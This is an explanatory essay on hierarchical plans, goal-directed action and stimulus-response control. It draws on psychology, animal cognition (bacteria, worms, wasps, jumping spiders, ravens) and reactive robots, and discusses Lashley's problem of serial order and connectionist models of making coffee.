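# Hierarchical plans, goal-directed action and stimulus-response control

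## What is a plan, and why is one needed between wanting and acting?

A hierarchical plan is a stored structure that divides a goal into subgoals, and those into actions. It lets a person or an animal act now towards a goal that is hours or many steps away. Psychologists proposed such plans in 1960 to fill a gap left by two rival accounts of behaviour. Some theorists tied each response to a stimulus, while others credited the animal with a picture of its surroundings but rarely explained how the picture led to movement. Researchers in artificial intelligence soon adopted the idea and wrote planning programs. How much behaviour such plans control is still disputed.

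*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960) opens with an ordinary day. While brushing her teeth, someone decides that today she will answer the letters she has been neglecting, and that there will be time after lunch. She does not list the correspondents or draft any replies. After lunch, if she remembers, she picks up a letter, reads it, thinks what to answer, perhaps looks something up, writes the reply, addresses an envelope, finds a stamp and mails it. According to the opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, the morning's decision needs to contain little more than the name of the activity, and she works out the details from that name when the time comes.

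Her goal is an empty letter tray. A goal here is a represented state of affairs that a system acts to bring about. A stamped envelope is a subgoal, because she wants it only as a means to the empty tray. *Constructing the context through goals and schemata* (2015) describes complex action as a sequence of smaller actions, each a means to the overarching goal, with simple movements, such as licking a flap, at the lowest level. The plan is the stored structure that links these means to their ends.

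### Reflex, feedback, habit and plan

Much of what she does that afternoon needs no plan. When she blows the dust off the pile, some of it comes back in her face and she blinks. Blinking at a puff of air is a reflex, an unlearned link between a stimulus and a response, and it happens whether or not she has a reason to blink.

A thermostat works by feedback control. It compares the room's temperature with a set value and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Wartime engineers built the same kind of loop into machines that aimed guns. These machines repeatedly sensed the target's position and moved the gun towards the point of interception. The AI researcher Philip Agre recounts in *Computation and Human Experience* (1997) how George Miller and other psychologists noticed that one could describe such a loop as pursuing a purpose.

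Our letter-writer moved house in the spring, but she writes her old address on the back of the envelope. She does not want the reply to go there, but the pen and the envelope are enough to set off the response. This is a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers whatever the outcome is now worth to the person. Most learned responses are more useful than this one. Marvin Minsky's example in *Levels of Mental Activities* is a woman who sees a car coming fast and has learned how to react. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes habits as insensitive both to the value of their consequences and to whether the response still causes them. It also proposes that people use habits as building blocks, with a goal-directed process selecting a whole practised sequence that then runs to its end with no check on the result of each step. If that is right, addressing an envelope can be both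 a habit and part of the letter plan.

Psychologists call an action goal-directed when it depends on what the agent expects it to bring about and on how much the agent now wants that outcome. Planned action is goal-directed in this sense, and it also draws on a stored arrangement of steps. For example, suppose a woman decides at seven in the morning to answer some letters, and goes to her desk after lunch to do so. Going to the desk is planned action. She goes because of the goal she set that morning, and if a colleague had answered the letters at eleven, she would have stayed where she was.

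In computer science, a policy is a rule from situations to actions, and the term covers all four cases. "If air hits the eye, blink" is a policy. The rule may also take into account past events and the current goal, so the letter-writer's whole afternoon can be described as a policy too. The term specifies which action goes with which circumstances, but not what happens inside the system. A stimulus-response mapping is much narrower, because it determines the action from what the system senses now and represents no goal. In *Execution-time Response*, Reid Simmons, a contributor to Hammond, Agre and colleagues (1990), described many mobile robots of the day as running on roughly such rules. The robots monitored everything relevant around them and used the rules to choose their next move. Simmons thought they reacted well, but that the method worked poorly as tasks grew in number and complexity,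 and that a new task typically required more sensors or processors.

### The rat buried in thought

When the three authors wrote, stimulus and response were the respectable terms in psychology. Many psychologists modelled behaviour on the reflex arc, the path from sense organ to muscle, and used Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioning to explain how experience adds new reflexes. Most soon found a chain of reflexes alone too simple and added reinforcement, the idea that events after a response, such as the arrival of food, affect whether the animal will make it again. This let them account for much behaviour that looks purposive. They could also claim that their theory was more economical because it relied on things anyone can see, such as a movement or a flash of light. The burden of proof therefore fell on whoever wanted to add a picture in the animal's head, which nobody can see.

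Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, held that a rat's brain is more like a map room than a telephone exchange. In his view, the rat turns incoming signals into a tentative map of its surroundings, which determines what it does. His best evidence came from rats that learned without showing it at first. Hugh Blodgett ran rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time. Another found none for six days, and its errors hardly fell. Food appeared on the seventh day, and errors dropped steeply in the days just after. The rats had evidently learned the blind alleys earlier, when there was no food to strengthen any response.

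Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt used a simpler, Y-shaped maze, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. They trained rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, rewarding them only with a return to a cage with other animals. Then they made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right.

Tolman's most famous experiment is weaker evidence that rats learn more than responses. He and his colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, blocked it, and offered a fan of new paths. The path the rats chose most often ended a few inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, warns that textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, so students take the result as final. It also notes that some researchers have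 since argued that psychologists should drop the notion of a cognitive map altogether. But the Y-maze experiment with hungry and thirsty rats supports the same conclusion without relying on any claim about shortcuts.

Edwin Guthrie, himself a stimulus-response theorist, also objected to Tolman's theory. He argued that even if the rat has a map, Tolman had explained only what it realises, judges and expects, and had not predicted what it will do. Guthrie wrote that this left the rat "buried in thought".

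The rats in the Y-maze had all learned that food was on the left and water on the right, knowledge that favours neither arm. If a rat is also thirsty, an onlooker expects it to turn right, but the theory contains no step in which the rat itself reaches that conclusion. *Images and Plans* criticises Tolman for this omission. He bridges the gap between map and behaviour himself when he infers the map from what the rat does, but he doesn't explain how the rat bridges it. The criticism carries some weight because *Images and Plans* sides with Tolman on nearly everything else.

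Wolfgang Köhler, who had studied problem-solving in chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War, was similarly criticized for assuming that an animal that grasps the whole layout of a problem will then behave sensibly. The neuropsychologist Karl Lashley told Köhler that his position reminded him of a bridge Lashley had recently seen opened at Dyea, Alaska. Nine miles of road, blasted along the cliffs, led to a magnificent steel bridge, but on the far side there was only forest, with a couple of bear trails going nowhere in particular.

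A defender of Tolman could supply the missing step for a single turn in a maze with one rule: go to the place on the map that holds what you lack. The letters are harder to explain this way. A woman who knows where the stamps are and wants the tray empty still has to do a dozen things in a workable order, and most of them, taken alone, bring her no nearer to an empty tray. So Guthrie was right that something has to turn knowledge into ordered movement. But his objection does not settle what that something is, because a rat with no stored plan could also reach the food by consulting its map afresh at every junction.

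### Image, value and Plan

Miller and his co-authors wanted to explain how an organism's inner representation of its world controls what it does. They had spent a year together at a research centre in California, asking whether cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, could contribute to psychology. *Information Processing* (2018) quotes their prologue to that effect. Their answer has two main parts, whose names they capitalized.

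The Image is everything the organism has learned about itself and its surroundings, including what it values. It is a much larger version of Tolman's map. The letter-writer's Image, for example, includes where the stamps are and that she would rather lose an hour than seem rude. Lois Bloom, a psychologist who studied how children learn language, therefore summarises the book in two terms: what we know, and how we use what we know in a plan for acting. Values have no mechanism of their own, and how a want starts one plan rather than another is a separate problem.

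The Plan is the new part. Agre quotes a definition of a Plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order in which operations are performed. A Plan consists of smaller Plans, which consist of still smaller ones, down to something like single muscle movements. In this theory, the whole hierarchy is built from a small feedback unit called test-operate-test-exit. A creature is executing a Plan when that Plan is actually controlling the order of its actions, so a Plan can exist without running, as the letter plan does all morning.

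They also proposed, with reasonable confidence, the scientific hypothesis that a Plan is essentially the same as a computer program. This was a good reply to Guthrie. Critics could call maps and schemas ghostly, but a program is a stored list of instructions that a computer carries out in the right order, with no small person inside the machine to read the list and decide to obey. Computers were physical systems in which a stored structure produced ordered activity, and psychologists could now ask whether brains contain anything like it.

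The comparison fits the letters only loosely, however, because a program spells out every operation before it runs, and the woman with the toothbrush has spelled out almost nothing. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* allows for this by letting "Plan" also mean a rough outline, which the organism fills in before it executes each part. In his contribution to the 1990 panel, Agre called this a profound ambiguity. If an agent retrieves or builds its whole plan before carrying it out, the plan explains the structure of the behaviour, but the agent is nearly rigid. If the agent puts the plan together as it goes along, we can see how it adapts, but the plan no longer explains that structure. Agre conceded that some complex mixture might be coherent. The letters suggest one, in which the woman fixes the headings at breakfast and works out the details at her desk. But the definition gives no way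 to tell, for a given piece of behaviour, how detailed the plan was before the agent began to act. Agre also complained that the book finds Plans everywhere in human life, which makes the hypothesis hard to test, and that it gives no detailed theory of how anyone makes a new one.

Oddly, the definition also does not mention goals. A spider's inherited routine for building a web would count as a plan, since it has parts within parts and runs in order, even if the spider has no representation of the finished web. Later definitions include goals. Grafman, Spector and Rattermann define a plan as a structured series of events that generally contains one or more goals, and their examples range from a string of key presses to the steps for landing a particular aircraft. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013) finds broad agreement among psychologists that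 plans are representations of behaviour for reaching a goal. It adds a condition from the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom a plan is also a structure of commitments. If the plan includes the goal, we can ask what happens to the goal while the agent is busy with something else.

### Holding a goal in abeyance

A goal is in abeyance when it stays stored and in force while the system works on something else first. The letter-writer holds the goal of writing her letter in abeyance all morning, through breakfast and whatever else she has to do. She does so again at ten past two, when she stops halfway down a page to look up a date in the files. Once she has the date, she returns to the sentence she left.

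None of the other three kinds of control allows for this. A reflex occurs when its stimulus does or not at all, so it can't be left pending. A thermostat stores a set value, but it acts only on the current difference between that value and the room's temperature. It cannot let the room cool for an hour in order to make it warmer tonight. A habit runs only when its situation occurs, and if the envelope never appears, nothing is left unfinished. At ten in the morning the letter-writer may look just like a colleague who has no thought of writing to anyone, but she has stored something that the colleague has not.

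A goal that is on hold can also shape what the agent does in the meantime. According to *The Forms and Structures of Chimpanzee Algae Fishing* (2026), an animal planning ahead for a reward at the third step must carry out the first two in a way that already allows for the third. More steps or a longer delay loosen the link between the early steps and the outcome and make planning harder.

The goal can get lost, too. In the original example, she turns to the letters after lunch only *if she remembers*. Kristian Hammond, another member of the 1990 panel, described a model of how an agent might remember. When something blocks a goal, the agent works out what conditions would favour it and files the goal in memory under a description of those conditions. The agent uses the same memory to make sense of its surroundings, so when it later recognises the conditions (a clear desk and a free hour,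 say), it also recalls the goal. The conditions bring back a goal rather than directly setting off a response, as a stimulus would. The agent then weighs the goal against whatever it is now doing, pursues it if it fits in, and otherwise suspends it again.

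## What can an organism do without a plan, and where does planning begin?

Many creatures find food and avoid trouble without keeping a goal in mind. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and has no nervous system, yet it swims towards places where food is more plentiful. Biologists understand unusually well how it does this, so it is a good example of what an organism can do with memory and feedback but nothing like a plan.

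### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes two movements that a bacterium makes by rotating about six thin filaments. When the filaments turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, called a run, for about one second on average. When they turn clockwise, they work separately and the cell tumbles, jerking about on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then runs again in a new, more or less random direction.

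The cell can change how long each run lasts, but it cannot steer towards food. Runs that happen to carry it towards more of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, tend to last longer, while runs in the other direction last about as long as usual. Over many runs, the cell therefore drifts up the gradient. In Berg's simulation of 100 cells swimming for ten minutes each, the average drift was 1.7 thousandths of a millimetre per second, about 8% of swimming speed.

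For this to work, the cell must detect whether the concentration is rising. It does so by comparing the present concentration with that of the recent past. Comparing its front with its back would not help, because a moving cell always meets more molecules at the front, so every direction would seem to be an improvement. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison goes. They fixed cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and released tiny pulses of attractant nearby. For about one second after a pulse, the motor was more likely than usual to turn in the running direction. It was then less likely than usual to do so for about three seconds, before returning to normal.

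The shift in the cell's tendency to run at time *t* is therefore proportional to ∫ *K*(*s*) *c*(*t* − *s*) d*s*, taken over the last four seconds. Here *c* is the concentration, *s* is how many seconds ago the cell met it, and *K* is its weight. The weight is positive for the most recent second and negative for the three before that. The two parts have equal areas, so a steady concentration cancels out, however high it is, and only a change affects the runs.

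The cell's memory consists of chemical tags called methyl groups, which enzymes slowly add to its receptors and remove again. The tags lag behind the concentration, so they reflect what it was a moment earlier. Mutants without these enzymes lack the three-second negative part of the response. Mayo and Soto (2025), in *Bacterial chemotaxis considering memory effects*, give a longer memory of tens of seconds, and the distance and speed they use imply about 19 seconds. Either way, the cell cannot hold a course for long, because water molecules jostle it and can turn it by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

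Even a very small memory makes a large difference. In *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio, 2025), simulated swimmers learned by trial and error when to switch between swimming and drifting. Those that could sense only their present distance from the target, which stood in for concentration, found it in about 0.6% of episodes at first and about 20% after a million episodes, when they were still slowly improving. Those that also received one bit of information about whether their last step had brought them closer reached about 94% in half as many episodes.

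Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, discusses measurements by Henry Mattingly and colleagues, who found that only about 1% of the information in the molecules arriving at a cell's surface reaches the signal that controls its motors. Real cells still make progress, although an ideal cell that used all the information drifted a few times faster in the group's simulations.

The methyl tags also provide feedback control, as a thermostat does. When a change in concentration makes tumbles rarer, the tags gradually bring them back to their usual rate. But the set value is a rate of tumbling. Nothing in the cell represents the place where the food is, or a concentration it has yet to reach, so a run cannot be a step towards a goal. In an experiment that Berg recounts, enzymes produced an attractant throughout the liquid, so the concentration rose everywhere at once. The cells swam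 at random as before, but all their runs became longer, whichever way they were heading. *E. coli* also cannot accept a loss now for a later gain, so if the only way to richer food leads through poorer water, the cell will get there only by luck.

### Levels of behaviour in a worm

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Its behaviour is organised in levels, which makes it look more like a candidate for planning. For *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales* (2020), Kaplan, Salazar Thula and colleagues filmed crawling worms and traced some 45,000 head bends. At the slowest level, a worm alternates between crawling forwards and backwards in a cycle of about 20 seconds. While it crawls, bends travel along its body about once every two seconds. It sometimes also makes head-casts, quick bends that die out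 before the middle of the body and repeat about once a second. Head-casts occur only during forward crawling and begin only at certain points in the slower bending cycle.

The same nesting appears in the worm's nervous system. Kaplan and colleagues recorded from neurons throughout the bodies of immobilised worms. The slow cycle that normally accompanies forward and backward crawling still ran, and the faster rhythms still occurred within it, although they were about ten times slower than in moving worms. So the nervous system can produce the hierarchy without feedback from movement.

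The worm seems to have a Plan in the 1960 sense of a hierarchical process that can control the order of operations. But the levels of its Plan are related differently from those in the letter-writer's. She looks for a stamp in order to post a letter, and if the drawer is empty she can borrow one. A head-cast happens during forward crawling, but that does not make it a means of crawling forwards. When Kaplan and colleagues silenced the neurons that drive head-casts, these became rare, but the body bends continued at their normal rate. If the bends had depended on head-casts as a goal depends on a subgoal, losing the head-casts should have delayed the bends or led the worm to try something else. The worm may still have goals elsewhere in its behaviour, but to show that, researchers would need evidence that it does one thing for the sake of another, and timing alone is not enough.

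### Machines that only react

*Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* describes a basic robotic vehicle controlled by a network that copies the worm's neural connections. The network's units are extremely simple, yet clusters of them became active together, as neurons do in the worm.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already shown on paper how little machinery such vehicles need. In his book *Vehicles* (1984), he imagined a cart with two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. If each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the cart swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross over, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. If each sensor slows the motor on its own side, the cart turns towards the lamp and comes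 to rest facing it. Braitenberg called these behaviours fear, aggression and love. He also argued that inventing such a mechanism is much easier than working it out by watching the behaviour, because observers tend to overestimate its complexity.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building real machines on similar principles in the mid-1980s. He gave them layers of control but no central plan. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could detect. Each layer had its own connections from sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override some of the signals in a lower one.

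Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from people's desks. Brooks described how it worked in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). When the robot's laser detected something shaped like a table, the robot drove up to it. Near a table it was more likely to detect a can, and it turned to face any that it found. The arm reached out once the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between the fingers. The modules controlling these actions sent each other no messages. If someone put a can straight into the hand, the hand closed and the arm drew back, just as they did at a desk.

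Herbert went to the desk in response to the desk itself, though an onlooker would naturally say that it went there to get a can. The onlooker's description predicts what Herbert does quite well. Each action changed what the robot sensed, and this set off the next action. The actions came in the right order because the designers had relied on the fact that cans in offices tend to be on tables. If Herbert passed a can while its hand was full, it could not store a reminder to come back.

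### The wasp at the burrow

For decades, the favourite example of this kind of behaviour was the digger wasp *Sphex*. The engineer Dean Wooldridge described it in 1963, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter later made it famous. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in, apparently to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. Wooldridge reported that this once happened forty times. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent until someone disturbs it.

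Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the field reports and found that some wasps stopped repeating the check. Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who published the test in 1879, did repeat it forty times on one wasp. But in another colony of the same species, wasps began dragging the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on an American wasp over several days. On two of the days she skipped the check after they had moved her prey four times, and on the last day after seven. Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from a popular science book that reported the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out.

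Later tests gave equally mixed results. Walter Teschner confirmed that one species could repeat the visit up to twenty times, but he never got more than four repeats from another. Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test, on 31 wasps. While each wasp was in her burrow, Brockmann moved the prey, using 15 positions in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time. Ten stopped repeating the visit and pulled the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

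The popular story is therefore wrong about digger wasps in general, though it roughly fits 12 of Brockmann's 31. Even for these, repeating the visit may be useful. Teschner pointed out that some wasps use it to turn round, so that they come out facing the prey. Brockmann thought that re-entering was probably an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest. A wasp that skips the check on the fifth attempt doesn't necessarily have a plan either, because her tendency to go in may simply have weakened with repetition.

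In some wasp species, the mother keeps several nests going at once and visits each one without food before deciding whether to bring more. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered caterpillars to wasps at their burrows. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps rejected the caterpillar, but just after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. The offer was the same, so the difference presumably came from what the wasps had found inside.

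Wasp mothers can retain such information for much longer than a minute. In the 1940s, the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends changed the contents of artificial nests and found that a mother's inspection affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and the next. A team led by Jeremy Field at the University of Exeter found that mothers can remember up to nine nests, feed their young in age order, and adjust the order if one dies. Only 1.5% of 1,293 deliveries went to the wrong nest, according to Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*.

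Yesterday's inspection affects the wasp's hunting today, so she cannot be following a rule that depends only on what she senses now. Her memory also lasts much longer than the few seconds of *E. coli*'s. Many plans require a long memory, but an animal can have one without planning. The wasp could do all of this with a record for each nest and an inherited rule that converts the record into a number of caterpillars. The experiments do not show that she represents a well-fed larva as a goal and works out what it requires.

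### A spider's detour

An experimenter can test for planning by setting a task in which the animal must first move away from what it wants, and then removing the target so that nothing in view can guide it. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test with *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and see exceptionally well. From the top of a tower, the spider could see two boxes, one holding lures made from prey spiders and the other holding pieces of leaf. A raised walkway led to each box. Water surrounded the apparatus, and *Portia* avoids water, so the spider had to climb down the tower, walk away from the prey to the foot of the correct walkway, and climb it.

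After the spider left the top of the tower, the experimenters removed the lures and the leaves. Each spider had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus before. Of the 266 spiders that chose a walkway, 251 chose the right one, compared with about 133 expected from guessing. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar test of 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider, all of which chose correctly more often than expected by chance. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* reports that octopuses, which have far larger brains, succeeded in about three out of four trials on a related task.

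Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* plans. They call it a Popperian creature, Dennett's term for an animal that works out a solution before it acts, whereas a Skinnerian creature has to learn from the consequences of its actions. But the spider may need only a short plan. In the 15-species test, the jumping spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they came down the tower. *Portia* might follow the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to the near end, and then remember only that end. This could be an inherited routine. Cross and colleagues agree that the ability is innate, but deny that this makes it inflexible.

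Even on this reading, the foot of the walkway is a subgoal. The spider chooses it because of where the prey is, and heads for it when it can no longer see the prey. This goes beyond anything *E. coli* or Herbert does. These experiments do not test how many such subgoals *Portia* could string together.

### Apes, ravens and the associative reply

The best-known claims for planning in larger animals come from experiments on saving tools. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained orangutans and bonobos to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus and let each ape choose among four objects, only one of which would work. The ape went to another room and returned an hour later, or 14 hours later in one version. If it brought the right tool back, it could get the reward. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a similar test on ravens. The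 birds learned to get good food by dropping a stone into an apparatus or giving a bottle cap to a person. They then had to choose the useful object from several options 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some trials, the other options included a small piece of food that they could eat at once.

The apes and the ravens chose the useful object well above the chance levels of 20 to 25%, and the ravens were nearly perfect by the end. They may have imagined the later occasion and prepared for it. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested whether a much simpler process would give the same results.

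His model stores two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the value of a particular action in a particular situation. The other, *w*, is the value of the situation itself. Suppose an action leads from one situation to a second, which has an inborn value *u* (high for food and zero for a stone) and a learned value *w*′. The two numbers then change as follows:

Δ*v* = α(*u* + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

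Here α is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2, and good food has a *u* of 6. When a simulated raven uses the stone in the apparatus and gets food, the value of being at the apparatus moves a fifth of the way towards 6. If it starts at zero, five rewards bring it to about 4. Picking up the stone also gains value because it leads to the apparatus, although it never produces food directly. At the test, the simulated raven usually takes whichever object has the highest value. It therefore usually chooses a stone or bottle cap whose value has risen well above 2 over a snack worth 2, and so appears to show self-control.

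Lind ran 500 simulated subjects through roughly the same training and tests as the real animals. They reproduced the main pattern, including the ravens' higher scores. He attributes those scores to more training and to the ravens having already learned that the useless objects brought no reward. When he removed the second equation, the simulated ravens came to prefer the snack, so simple stimulus-response learning was not enough. The model never represents the next day, but its stored values persist overnight, so the long delays that make the original results so striking made little difference.

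The simulations did worse than the real ravens on the stone task. They also did not match the results of a control test that Mulcahy and Call included to rule out conditioning. In this test, apes got the reward if they came back with the tool, but did not have to use it. Two new apes brought the right tool in only 2 out of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. This is some evidence that the apes who saved tools were doing more than repeating a rewarded choice, but only two animals took the test, and Lind doubts that anyone can say what the result means.

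Lind has shown that associations could explain most of these results, but not that they do. He suggests testing animals without rewards so that they cannot learn during the test, as researchers already do when they look for habits in rats. His explanation is weaker for the spider experiment, because his model needs rewarded trials to learn from and *Portia* had none on that apparatus. The spider may still have been following an inherited routine, but for now it provides better evidence of planning than the ravens do.

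### Tomasello's stages of agency

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has proposed an order in which these abilities evolved. He does not count *C. elegans* as an agent, because it reacts to stimuli without pursuing a goal. *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) starts from the feedback loop and adds a level of control at each stage, as competitors and predators made animals' surroundings less predictable. Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, describes three stages before humans. The first vertebrates, for which he uses lizards as a model, were goal-directed agents that could decide only whether to act. Early mammals, represented by squirrels, were intentional agents. Planning begins at this stage, because they could represent several possible actions and choose between them in advance. Great apes could also review their own decisions.

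The behaviour described here for the bacterium and the worm fits this scheme well enough, but *Portia* fits less easily. The spider does not strictly contradict Tomasello, because he is tracing the line that led to humans and planning may have evolved more than once. But it makes it harder to argue that planning required a mammal's brain. As part of his evidence that young infants cannot yet choose between alternatives, Tomasello notes that until about 11 months they tend to reach straight for a toy behind glass and bang into it. *Portia* walked away from its prey on the first attempt. The tasks differ, since the spider could see both routes and had water to deter it from going straight across. Still, if success at a detour is evidence that a child can choose between alternatives, it should be some evidence that a spider can too.

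The tool-saving experiments support Tomasello's later stages less than they seem to. Tomasello himself warns against reading too much into an apparent choice. He suggests that six-month-old infants who reach for the nicer of two toy animals may simply be attracted to it, without comparing it with the other. Lind's model gives a similar explanation for why a raven takes the bottle cap and leaves the snack.

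## Why is a chain of reflexes not enough for ordered behaviour?

Each of the robot Herbert's actions set off the next by changing what it sensed. In the early twentieth century, Margaret Washburn, John Watson and other behaviourists explained human sequences in much the same way. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) describes the behaviourists' proposed mechanism, called a reflex chain. Sensations from the first movement trigger the second, and sensations from the second trigger the third. On this view, a pianist plays the fourth note because of what it felt like to play the third.

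Greenwald (1970), in *Sensory Feedback Mechanisms in Performance Control*, distinguishes a chain of reflexes from feedback control by what triggers each response. In a chain, the sensations of a correct movement trigger the next one, whereas in a feedback loop an error triggers a response. The chain is the more ambitious idea, because it is meant to explain the order of a whole performance without any representation of that whole.

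### Lashley's objections

In "The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior" (1951), Karl Lashley rejected the theory that ordered behaviour is a chain of reflexes, in which sensory feedback from each movement triggers the next. One of his objections was that movements can continue when something interrupts this feedback. Another was that feedback can be too slow. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* explains that when people type or play an instrument, the gap between two movements is often shorter than the time feedback from the first would need to trigger the second. It also says that Lashley's critique had less influence on research with animals because his examples were human.

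These two objections count against a chain in which sensory feedback from each movement triggers the next. They do not rule out a chain inside the brain, in which the command for one movement directly triggers the command for the next without waiting for feedback.

Lashley also pointed to mistakes in speech. Someone who means to say "barn door" may say "darn bore". The *d* comes out before the sounds that should lead up to it, so it must have been ready in some form before its turn. Later experiments also suggest that people prepare ahead. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that people can take longer to start a sequence when it is longer or more complex, as one would expect if they prepare some of the later parts before making the first movement. A chain of reflexes would not require this, because each movement would trigger the next.

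Lashley's most general objection to reflex chains was that the same action can be followed by different actions on different occasions. He wrote a sentence about a millwright in which the sound "right" occurs six times, with four spellings, and a different word follows it each time. If the sound alone triggered the next word, nobody could read the sentence aloud.

### The sequence A-B-A-C

A simple case of this problem is a sequence of the form A-B-A-C, such as typing the word "even", where *e* comes before *v* the first time and before *n* the second. Suppose the typist has her eyes shut, so that pressing *e* feels the same both times. A rule that gives one next key for each sensation then cannot produce both *v* and *n*. Choosing at random helps only a little, because a rule that picks *v* with probability *p* and otherwise picks *n* types "even" with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is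 never more than a quarter.

A chain inside the brain has the same problem, since the command for *e* would also have to trigger two different commands. But the argument depends on the two stimuli being the same. If the typist watched the screen, "e" and "eve" would look different, and a rule could use that difference. Herbert could work without any memory of its past actions because its surroundings usually looked different after it acted.

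When the stimuli are the same, the typist needs some internal state, meaning something inside her that differs between the two occasions. A switch with two positions is enough:

| Last key | Switch | Next key | New position of switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | *e* | 0 |
| *e* | 0 | *v* | 1 |
| *v* | 1 | *e* | 1 |
| *e* | 1 | *n* | 0 |

Nothing in this table represents the finished word or a wish to type it. A memory of the last two keys, which is less memory than *E. coli* has, would work just as well because the first *e* follows nothing and the second follows *v*.

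An internal state can also affect behaviour without serving any purpose at the time. In an experiment that Rosenbaum and colleagues describe, people slid a rod across a table to move an image of their arm towards a target on a screen. Sometimes an obstacle was in the way. When the next trial had no obstacle, people often still curved their movement needlessly, even towards a different target. The more often and the more recently they had met obstacles, the more their path curved.

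### Does the state have to be a hierarchy?

A longer sequence may need more state, but that state does not have to be hierarchical. A numbered list with a pointer to the current line can produce any fixed sequence, however often its items repeat. The argument from recurring items therefore does not establish Lashley's view that people's plans have levels.

Other evidence does suggest that plans have levels. When speakers swap two words by mistake, they usually exchange a noun for a noun or a verb for a verb. Rosenbaum and colleagues give the example of a baseball announcer who says "two out and one runs". He puts the plural ending on the wrong word, but pronounces it like a *z*, as "runs" requires, rather than like the *s* in "outs". He seems to have selected a plural ending before settling how it would sound. People also pause longer before a larger phrase, which shows grouping. And they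 learn 123, 234, 345 much more easily than 143, 256, 265, although a bare list would need the same number of entries for each.

People group the parts of what they do, so a flat list of actions poorly describes how they do it. A further claim is that the brain contains a separate element for each group, or for the goal that each group serves. Psychologists tested that claim with computer models of someone making a cup of coffee.

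### Making coffee with and without goal units

In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (2000), Cooper and Shallice described a model whose units are called schemas. Those at the bottom stand for simple actions, such as picking something up, and those higher up stand for larger parts of the task, such as adding sugar. Active schemas pass activation to those below them and compete with their neighbours. Goal nodes between the levels control the flow of activation, and a higher schema stays active until the model has achieved that schema's subgoals.

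The model made coffee in an orderly way, but when Cooper and Shallice disturbed it, it made many of the mistakes that patients make after certain kinds of brain damage. It left out steps when they weakened the influence of higher schemas, and repeated steps when they weakened the competition between schemas.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, objected that the modellers had built in the structure by hand and had not explained how anyone might learn it. The model also held back each schema until the earlier steps were complete but had no mechanism for detecting their completion, so the modellers had assumed part of what they were supposed to explain. Botvinick and Plaut also described a waiter with three regular customers, one who takes no sugar, one who takes one spoonful and one who takes two. A single sugar schema cannot distinguish between the customers,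 but separate schemas fail to capture how much the routines have in common.

Their own model was a recurrent network, which means that its internal activity at each step feeds into the next:

*h*(*t*) = σ(*W x*(*t*) + *U h*(*t* − 1))

Here *x*(*t*) lists the features of the object the network is looking at and of the one it is holding, *h*(*t*) is the activity of 50 internal units, and *W* and *U* are connection strengths set by training. The function σ converts each unit's total input to a value between 0 and 1. The internal activity drives output units, and the most active of these determines the action. No unit was assigned to a schema or a goal. The term *h*(*t* − 1) has the same function as the typist's switch.

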